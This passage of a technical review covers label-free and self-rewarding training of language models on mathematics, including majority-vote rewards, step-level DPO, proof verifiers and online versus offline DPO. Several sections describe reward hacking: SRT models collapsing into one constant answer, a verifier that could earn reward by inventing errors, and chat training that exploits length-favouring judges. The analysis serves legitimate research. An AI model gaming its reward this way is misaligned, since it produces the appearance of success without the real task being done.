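ScPO updates its labels once per round, while Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a 2025 method, recalculates them at every step of reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and each one gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compares each reward with the average of the other 31, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. SRT has no vote threshold, so it trains even on problems where the most common answer gets few votes.

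Its developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and the general Qwen3-14B-Base. They compared training each model on votes with training it on the true answers, using three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, the 1983 to 2023 papers of the American competition AIME, and DAPO, a harder collection. They tested mainly on later AIME papers and AMC, another American competition, and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

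| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gains similar to those with true answers | Stable |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | As good as true answers or better, over ten passes | Mixed |
| DAPO | Matched true answers early, then collapsed | Collapsed |

The early results are the best evidence that a vote can replace an answer key in reinforcement learning too. The developers also found that the model's votes became more accurate as it improved, which is the virtuous circle that Yuan and colleagues hoped for with a model judge. On DAPO, however, accuracy on all three competition tests later dropped suddenly, while the run with true answers kept improving.

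### How agreement rose while accuracy fell

The reward in SRT depends only on whether the solutions agree. A model that answers "1" to every problem has perfect agreement, so it earns the highest possible reward. Training on DAPO ended in almost exactly this state. After the collapse, the developers found that the model produced random tokens followed by the same final answer for every problem.

This goes further than the mistake in the 45% example, where the model becomes certain of a wrong answer it already favoured. After the collapse, its answer has nothing to do with the question. The model can give the same answer to every prompt, and on difficult problems this is easier to learn than the mathematics. It can't easily recover, because once all 32 solutions match, the votes no longer provide a training signal.

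The training reward gives no warning of the collapse because it keeps rising throughout. But during the collapse, the penalty for diverging from the starting model also rose suddenly, and the model's choice of tokens became far more random. Developers can monitor both without knowing the correct answers.

### Early stopping, fixed labels and easier problems

SRT's developers tried three ways to avoid the collapse on DAPO. The simplest was to stop training before it happened, though this also ended the improvement. To decide when to stop, they held out 1% of the problems, with their true answers, and tracked the model's accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the competition tests, so a few labelled problems were enough to find a good stopping point.

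The second remedy was to keep the labels constant throughout training. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced one majority-vote answer for each problem, and the model in training was rewarded for matching those stored answers. Answering "1" to everything no longer earned much reward, because few of the stored answers were "1". Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary SRT had at its best. If SRT's success had depended heavily on votes becoming more accurate as the model improved, fixed labels should have done worse, so the gains seem to have come mostly from what the model could already work out before training.

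The developers also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by how often the original model was correct or, without an answer key, by how strongly its solutions agreed. With either selection, the model went through the problems three times without collapsing and reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on the easy problems. The developers call this curriculum learning, although the model never moved on to the harder two thirds.

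Better labels on easy problems are only part of the explanation. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, meaning that about nine in ten solutions matched the majority. After that, the votes changed the model only slightly, so it had little chance to learn the fixed-answer trick. The developers expect it could still collapse with longer training.

### Voting on the test questions

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, trains a model on the same questions it will be tested on. The model is not given the correct answers, and the reward comes from a majority vote among its own answers. In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME rose by 159% in relative terms, so a score of 10% would become about 26%.

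SRT's developers tried the same thing on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and saw no collapse. By the end, the model's repeated attempts at nearly every problem all gave the same answer, as the theory predicts, but the answer varied from problem to problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model settles on an answer to each problem before it can learn a shortcut that works for all of them, after which further training can't raise its reward.

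They also compared the trained model with the original on majority-vote accuracy, a stricter test than single-answer accuracy. The gain was noticeable but limited, so much of the benefit of training on test questions is available without training, by sampling many solutions and taking a vote.

### Rewards from the model's confidence

Majority voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Intuitor (Zhao et al., 2025) uses the model's confidence instead, so in principle it could also reward open-ended writing such as a travel blog post. At every token, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The reward, called self-certainty, is the average of this measure over the answer. It is high when the model has little doubt about what to write next.

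Confidence is a weaker sign of correctness than agreement between separate solutions, because a model can assign high probability to every word of a wrong argument. It also seems to be the more dangerous reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains models on mathematics with votes, self-certainty or a related reward based on entropy, and compares them before and after training collapses. With all three rewards, the collapse badly lowered scores on GSM8K, AIME and two other mathematics tests. The models trained on votes still did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, and most of their reasoning remained orderly even when the final answer was wrong. The models trained on self-certainty or entropy got worse on those other tasks too.

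The collapse under voting was milder than SRT's collapse into random tokens. The models and training problems differed, so a collapse under voting need not take the same form every time. *Co-rewarding* also proposes a remedy that bases the reward on agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it, which makes it harder to earn a reward through mere repetition. When Qwen3-8B rephrased the questions instead of the larger Qwen3-32B, every score changed by less than three points, so the quality of the rephrasing matters only a little.

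### Dependence on the model

Much of the evidence for voting in reinforcement learning comes from Qwen models, especially those specialised in mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests whether the gains extend to other models, using long training runs with votes and with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model and training problems | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
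|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | Stable | Collapsed after about 200 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Reward jumped, then accuracy fell | Collapsed completely |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | Accuracy fell as the reward rose | Accuracy fell as the reward rose |

Of all the combinations in the study, only the specialised mathematics model trained with majority votes avoided failure. This may be because its most common answer is right more often, so rewarding agreement mostly rewards correctness too. These are small models, and larger ones may take longer to collapse, but SRT's results with a 14-billion-parameter model show that size doesn't prevent collapse on hard problems.

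Llama's failure doesn't contradict ScPO's success with Llama models. ScPO trained for only two rounds, discarded problems without a clear majority, kept its labels fixed within each round and used true answers to decide when to stop. In later SRT experiments, fixed labels and early stopping each prevented the collapse on DAPO, so ScPO's success may owe as much to these limits as to the vote.

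## Judging each reasoning step and each proof

Majority votes and answer keys both judge a solution by its final answer, so neither shows where a wrong solution went wrong. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that had to find the smallest positive x for which x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model reduced this to finding the remainder of −2505. It then added 12 × 210 but got 30 instead of 15, so its final answer was 6 instead of 3. Its first three steps were right, and its plan for the fourth would have worked.

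If this solution is the rejected one in a DPO pair, training lowers the probability of its correct steps as well as the wrong one, except for any opening it shares word for word with the chosen solution. The model samples each solution separately, so it will often phrase the same correct step differently. According to Lai and colleagues, most wrong solutions in mathematics begin correctly and contain their first error in the middle.

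### Step-DPO: two next steps after a shared beginning

Step-DPO compares two possible next steps instead of two whole solutions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_{<k}$ is the correct steps before step $k$, $s_w$ is a correct version of step $k$, and $s_l$ is a wrong one. This is the DPO loss with the earlier steps moved into the prompt. The loss no longer pushes down the probability of those earlier steps, but the probabilities of both versions of step $k$ can still fall together, as those of two whole solutions can in standard DPO.

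Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 such pairs in three stages:

1. The model solved problems with known answers in numbered steps, and a program kept the solutions that ended in a wrong answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person read each of these solutions and marked the first wrong step, which became the rejected one.
3. The model continued several times from the last correct step. A program kept the continuations that reached the known answer, and the first step of one of them became the chosen step.

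The model wrote both steps in every pair, but the labels came from an answer key and from GPT-4 or people.

The gains on MATH ranged from 1.0 points for Qwen2-7B to 3.0 for Qwen2-72B, and those on GSM8K ranged from 0 to 1.6. Most of the models had already been trained on 299,000 worked solutions, so they had less room to improve than the Llama 2 model that Pang and colleagues trained. With 5,000 pairs each, DPO raised Qwen2-72B from 61.7% to 62.5% on MATH, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. Qwen2-7B scored 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, a difference of 40 problems out of 5,000, which could be due to chance.

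Lai and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 write the corrected steps. Qwen2-7B then reached 55.1%, against 55.8% when it wrote the corrections itself. They think Qwen2-7B gives GPT-4's wording such a low probability that it is hard to raise through training. The difference is again small, but it is consistent with the common practice of training a model on its own answers.

### Full-Step-DPO and the source of step labels

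Xu and colleagues retested Step-DPO against their own method, Full-Step-DPO, on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all with supervised training in mathematics. The table gives the scores on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | DPO on whole solutions | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
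| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Step-DPO's gains were small here too, and one model got slightly worse. On two harder sets of exam and university problems, Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons.

Lai and colleagues had trained Qwen2-7B with ordinary DPO and seen a gain of 0.2 points, so the model's collapse under ordinary DPO in Xu and colleagues' runs must depend on the choice of pairs or the training settings. The collapse is therefore not strong evidence against judging whole solutions. Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which ties the model to its starting point much more loosely than the 0.4 Lai and colleagues used for models of this size.

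Full-Step-DPO uses every step of both solutions but gives each step its own weight. A process reward model, which is a network that scores individual steps, gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(chosen)},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(rejected)}$$

Training raises the probability of good steps most in the chosen solution and lowers the probability of bad steps most in the rejected one. With γ at 0.5, the value Xu and colleagues used, the heaviest step in a solution can weigh at most about 1.65 times as much as the lightest, so a perfectly good step in a rejected solution still gets at least 60% of the downward push that the worst step gets. Such mild weighting can hardly explain the whole gap between 20.0% and 55.4%. The reward model also helps select which solutions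 to pair, and that may matter as much.

Xu and colleagues call their reward model self-supervised because it learns from solutions the model generated, but its labels come from an answer key. They marked every step of a solution as good if the final answer was correct and as bad if it wasn't, so all steps in a solution get the same label. The reward model can still learn to tell steps apart, because correct early steps appear in both right and wrong solutions, while serious errors appear mostly in wrong ones.

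A more careful way to label a step is to continue from it several times and count how often the continuations reach the correct answer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels steps this way for its Step-DPO runs, with at least eight continuations per step. *GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for preferring steps that improve the chance of success. If the chosen step always has the higher advantage, meaning that it raises the expected reward more, the per-step DPO loss has the same best solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage. The theorem assumes that someone can measure the advantage, which in mathematics normally requires the correct answer.

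### Process-based Self-Rewarding: the model compares its own steps

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (March 2025), the model being trained chooses between the candidate steps itself. The researchers started from the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Neither judged steps reliably at first. With three examples in the prompt, the smaller model picked the better of two steps 57.2% of the time and the larger one 73.4%.

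The researchers built the judging examples as follows:

1. They trained another model, Qwen2.5-72B, on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual reasoning steps. It learned to mark a step as good or bad.
2. A tree search explored different ways of continuing a solution. At each point this reward model scored the candidate steps, and the best and worst became a pair.
3. OpenAI's o1 compared the two steps in each pair and explained its choice, once in each order.
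4. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the reward model.

This produced 4,679 examples, of which they set 500 aside for testing. They also had o1 divide 28,889 existing solutions into numbered steps without changing the content. Supervised training on both sets produced M1.

To generate preference pairs, M1 writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares each with the other five. A candidate's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of others it beats. The best candidate is added to the solution and becomes the chosen step of a preference pair, and the worst becomes the rejected step. M1 then writes six candidates for the following step. If all six have the same score, a program deletes the previous step and its pair, and M1 tries again from there. Training on the pairs with a loss like Step-DPO's produces M2.

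M1 worked through 400 problems in this way, M2 through 800 and M3 through 1,200, which led to M4. These rounds used no reference answers and no outside judge, although the judge they did use had learned from outside models.

The researchers chose comparisons over scores after testing GPT-4o, which agreed with people on 88% of comparisons between two steps but only 32% of scores for whole solutions. The test changed both the size of the unit judged and the form of the judgment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using comparisons. The figures also exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would agree with people on about half of the comparisons and far fewer of the scores.

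### Results from M1 to M4

The baseline was the original self-rewarding loop, which scores whole answers on a five-point rubric. Each entry lists the accuracy of M1 and then M4, in percent.

| Test | 7B, whole solutions | 7B, steps | 72B, whole solutions | 72B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 → 88.3 | 88.5 → 88.8 | 92.9 → 92.8 | 92.6 → 93.7 |
| MATH | 69.0 → 70.2 | 69.5 → 73.3 | 76.4 → 76.1 | 75.6 → 76.6 |
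| Gaokao 2023 | 61.6 → 63.9 | 61.8 → 65.2 | 67.3 → 66.2 | 67.3 → 68.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6 → 37.6 | 36.0 → 38.7 | 41.8 → 44.0 | 41.8 → 44.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 6.7 → 13.3 | 16.7 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 23.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0 → 45.0 | 45.0 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 42.5 | 45.0 → 57.5 |
| Average | 51.9 → 53.1 | 51.3 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 55.8 | 55.9 → 60.6 |

Judging each reasoning step raised both models' scores on every test. The best result was the 7B model's gain of 3.8 points on MATH, which is too large to attribute to chance on a test of 5,000 problems. The original method raised the same model's score by 1.2 points.

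The averages look more impressive than they should, because they give AIME's 30 problems as much weight as the thousands in MATH. AMC is also small and appears from the scores to have 40 problems. After training, the 72B model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, and these eight account for about four fifths of its average gain. On the other four tests it improved by 1.3 points on average. The lead over the original method also depends on a few problems. After M3, the two 72B models averaged 59.3% and 58.5%, and most of the final gap appeared in the last round, when the original method's model solved two fewer AIME problems and four fewer AMC problems than before.

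Most of the progress also came before self-rewarding began. Supervised training raised the 7B model's average from 36.1% to 51.3%, and three rounds of self-rewarding then added 4.4 points. For the 72B model, the gains were 7.3 and 4.7 points.

Almost all of the judge's improvement came from supervised training on verdicts from outside models. On the 500 test pairs, this training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8% and the 72B model's from 73.4% to 95.6%. After three rounds of self-rewarding, the scores were 92.2% and 95.6%. The researchers report that accuracy rises, dips and recovers as the model gets better at mathematics, but the largest of these changes after M1 is six pairs. The test pairs are also fairly easy, since they include only cases where o1 and the reward model agreed. They measure how well the model reproduces its teachers' verdicts, and no one separately checked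 how many of those verdicts were right.

The same judge is useful without further training. Letting the 72B version of M1 choose the best of six candidates at every step while answering raised its average from 55.9% to 58.2%, about half the gain from three rounds of training. The same search raised M4's average from 60.6% to 62.4%.

Training made the steps fewer and longer. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half, so total length stayed roughly the same. The judge apparently favoured steps that covered more of the solution, perhaps because a longer step brings the solution closer to its end. If this continued over many rounds, the steps would grow towards whole solutions, and the method would lose the fine detail that judging individual steps was meant to provide.

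### A model that checks and revises its own solution

A trained judge can also help a model while it is answering. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to solve a problem, judge whether the solution is correct, and try again if it isn't. They use "self-rewarding" for this verdict, but the training reward comes from a program that checks the final answer against the correct one.

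In one of their examples, the model must count the three-letter words that contain both A and B, using only the letters A to E and allowing repetition. It first answers 38. In its self-evaluation, it subtracts the 101 words that lack at least one of the two letters from the 125 possible words, gets 24, and declares its solution wrong. Its revised solution gives 24, which is correct. In this case the model checked its work by solving the problem again, so its judgment depended on its ability to solve the problem.

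Models rarely produce this sequence of their own accord. Xiong and colleagues therefore assembled it in pieces:

- The model wrote 50 solutions to each training problem, from sets such as GSM8K and MATH.
- It evaluated each solution eight times, and a program kept one evaluation that agreed with the answer key.
- For wrong solutions, the model heard that it had made a mistake and wrote eight revisions. The program looked for ones that reached the correct answer.
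- For correct solutions, the researchers also told the model that it was wrong, and collected revisions that stayed correct.

The last group prepares the model for cases where it wrongly judges a correct answer to be incorrect. For this group, the researchers trained it only on the second solution, not the mistaken verdict, so it learned to keep a correct answer under criticism without learning to criticise correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its last answer was correct.

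The model wrote all the training text itself, which is why Xiong and colleagues say that they use only self-generated data. But they used the answer key to select which verdicts and revisions the model learned from, so their experiment tests whether a model can learn to recognise its own errors when correct labels are available.

The results suggest that it can. The trained models did better than models that were only prompted to review and revise their work, and about as well as systems that used a separate reward model for feedback. The comparison with prompted revision is the closest to a test without the trained checker, and it suggests that training matters more than the chance to try again. But the models were trained in both checking and revising, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning on final answers alone didn't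 reliably improve self-correction. It made no significant difference whether the models gave their verdicts as "yes" or "no" or as special markers.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs without an answer key

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws, and tend to rate their own proofs as correct even when a separate checker easily finds the errors. The researchers first trained a verifier, then used its scores to train a model to write proofs.

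To get the first labels, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had an existing DeepSeek model write the proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained the verifier to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

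A verifier can earn full marks under this reward by giving a bad proof a score of 0, even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, trained a meta-verifier on these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

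In this comparison, training the verifier with a meta-verifier improved its explanations but not its grades. The improvement in the explanations is uncertain, because the verifier had been trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured it. The set-up resembles the meta-judge of Wu and colleagues, except that expert labels gave this meta-verifier information that the verifier lacked.

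The model that writes proofs also has to evaluate them. Leaving aside the format check, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-evaluation. Suppose the proof is worthless, so $s$ is 0. If the model claims full marks, it earns nothing. If it gives itself 0 and explains the errors well, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-evaluation earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes, and otherwise by admitting them.

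Experts graded the final model's proofs as complete on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results required a great deal of computation as well as good training. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

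The checker's contribution to this is harder to determine, because Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model without it. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, proofs received better grades from the final verifier when the model could evaluate and revise them up to seven times. The proofs the model rated highest also received clearly better grades than its average ones. But the model had learned to write proofs that such a verifier accepts, so any error the verifier regularly misses would inflate these grades. The same problem affects a comparison on 91 other problems in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the competition results, which experts graded.

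### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the model's proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, and an unchanged verifier misses more of them. Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs, at first with experts who used its analyses to speed up their work. They then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verifications check whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
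3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or drop out.

The procedure relies on many attempts being more likely to find an error than one, and on a reported error being easier to confirm than to discover. Extra computation can therefore produce a better label than the verifier gives in a single attempt, which a judge needs to improve on its own output. A simple majority vote over scores would lack this advantage because it would discard an error identified in only a few analyses.

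In the last two training rounds, automatic labels completely replaced the experts' labels. This is closer to a self-improving judge than the step-comparing model, whose accuracy stayed at the level it had reached with outside labels. The procedure still depends on the experts' earlier work, because if the meta-verifier confirmed imaginary errors or dismissed real ones, its mistakes would carry over into every later label. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement and don't report how much the verifier's accuracy changed after the experts stopped labelling.

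## Offline and online preference training compared on mathematics and chat

By the end of a round of iterative DPO, the model is training on answers that an older version of it wrote. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, measured how this affects performance by training the same model on older and on fresher answers, in mathematics and in chat. An answer key labelled the mathematical solutions and a separate reward model scored the chat answers, so the study separates the effect of the training method from how well the model judges answers, which the self-rewarding experiments could not do.

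### The synchronisation step

The training system keeps two copies of the model, one that writes answers and one that trains on them. Every $s$ training steps, the system replaces the writing copy with the current trained one. The number $s$ is called the synchronisation step.

- In offline training, $s$ is infinite, so every answer comes from the starting model.
- In semi-online training, $s$ was 10 or 100 for mathematics and 5 or 10 for chat.
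- In online training, $s$ is 1, so the current model writes every batch.

Iterative DPO is semi-online training with a very large $s$. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. The researchers ran it only online because its theory doesn't clearly cover answers generated by earlier versions of the model.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection of school and competition problems. The researchers removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. For each remaining problem, a program randomly picked one correct and one wrong solution from the model's attempts, skipping the problem if the attempts were all correct or all wrong. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the researchers used the answer the reward model scored highest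 as the chosen answer and the one it scored lowest as the rejected answer.

### Results in mathematics

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

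Offline DPO achieved about half the gain of online DPO. On Math500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, it added 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. But the answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. Updating the copy that writes them every 100 steps ($s = 100$), or every 6,400 problems at 64 per step, worked as well as updating it at every step. Less frequent updates can also save time, because the copy can answer all the problems in an interval in parallel.

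Online DPO scored less than a point above GRPO on the two larger tests and slightly below it on AMC. Changing GRPO's group size made a larger difference. With four solutions per problem instead of eight, GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500.

To test whether DPO wastes information by using only two solutions per problem, the researchers paired every correct solution with every wrong one and averaged the losses. Neither this nor adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made a substantial difference.

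In mathematics, the offline and online DPO runs differed in their reference model as well as in the freshness of their training responses. The offline run kept the reference fixed, while the semi-online and online runs updated it together with the copy of the model that generated responses. Updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point. It also kept training stable, because the online model could collapse into very short answers when the reference was fixed. The starting model's shorter solutions were more often correct, which may have led the model to favor short answers during training.

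### Results in chat

The table shows length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2, with two judges for each test. The original table appears to have two column headings swapped, so the column order here follows the scores the paper repeats elsewhere.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
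| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 5 | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the two judges, online DPO scored about 27 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 points higher on Arena-Hard. The reference model stayed fixed in all the chat runs, so a changing reference can't explain this gap. Online DPO also beat GRPO in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge, but GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

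With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model scores far higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (43.5%), a model almost nine times its size, though the larger model is still ahead on Arena-Hard. Some of the chat gain may come from learning what model judges score highly rather than from better answers. The reward model used in training favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. The researchers tried to limit this by selecting saved copies of the model using a length-adjusted reward.

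### Training on both kinds of task

Lanchantin and colleagues then used online DPO to combine the two kinds of training, with GPT-4o judging the chat tests.

| Training | Math500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
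| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8% | 61.2% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's Math500 score by 12 points. Chat training can therefore reduce accuracy in mathematics even when a capable outside model supplies the reward. In the original self-rewarding experiment, GSM8K scores slipped while the win rate in chat doubled, but that slip needn't mean that the model misjudged its own mathematics.

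The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat lost all of its gain in mathematics. Mixing both kinds of prompt in each batch preserved nearly all of that gain.

The combined runs did better in chat than training on chat alone, but two of them also used far more chat prompts, at least 50,000 instead of 1,000. The run that did chat first and then mathematics is a better test of whether mathematics training improves chat, because its second stage contained no chat prompts. That stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points and the Arena-Hard score by 12. The researchers suggest that the scores rose because both tests include mathematics and coding questions, on which a reward for correct answers helps.

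### Earlier comparisons of DPO with PPO

In 2024, researchers mostly compared offline DPO with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains online, on answers sampled from the current model. These comparisons therefore changed the loss and how recently the answers were sampled at the same time.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a theoretical weakness of DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model assigns the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, however the model divides the rest. The model could therefore assign 0.1 to the first answer and 0.9 to the third, although the data contain no preference for the third. PPO can't reach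 this result because its penalty becomes infinite if the model assigns any probability to the third answer.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on comparisons between safe and unsafe answers. After offline DPO, 71.8% of the model's answers were safe. Training on new answers written by the model and labelled by a reward model raised the figure to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as with PPO. The labels changed along with the answers, so the new answers may not explain all of the improvement. The iterative DPO models were also much less helpful than the PPO model.

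DPO did badly at programming, even though test cases gave almost perfect labels. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO, but only 3.2% after iterative DPO. It solved none after offline DPO and wrote a lot of meaningless code. The offline pairs used programs from the data set rather than programs the model had written.

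Tuning accounts for part of PPO's lead. On the easiest problems in APPS, another programming set, the same model scored 44.4% with tuned PPO and 34.2% with iterative DPO. An earlier PPO version, with small batches and without two other improvements, scored 18.0%, lower than iterative DPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found smaller differences when they trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same five preference sets with DPO and with PPO. On average, PPO led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 0.1 in instruction following. Most of the difference in reasoning came from one data set, where PPO led by 5.4 points. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning when given a mathematics problem, which may explain why they did better.

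The same study also varied the reward model while keeping PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 53.0% to 58.0%, but raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 only from 26.1% to 26.7%. Larger reward models did not consistently help mathematics, though. One with 70 billion parameters, trained on a broader mixture of data, brought GSM8K accuracy to only 51.5%.

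### Iterative DPO and reinforcement learning on reasoning

Researchers returned to the comparison in 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 had shown how much reinforcement learning with checkable answers could improve reasoning. In a February blog post, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using iterative DPO with a rule-based reward. The page for their released models, *Online-DPO-R1*, describes the results on five mathematics tests as comparable to PPO's.

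Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, reached a similar conclusion with the same starting model. They ran six rounds of DPO on 8,000 MATH problems, using an answer key for the labels. The final model averaged 48.2% on five tests, while two models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning averaged 48.8% and 47.7%. The DPO training needed only one GPU with 80 GB of memory, whereas one of the reinforcement-learning runs used 32 GPUs for a day and a half.

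In a separate experiment, the gain from a single round of DPO depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over four tests rose from 56.7% to 63.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 25.4% to 25.7%. On Math500, Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt rose by 10 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 88%, so the training made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

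The results were less favourable in Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several methods:

| Training | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| Supervised, on correct solutions only | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
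| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

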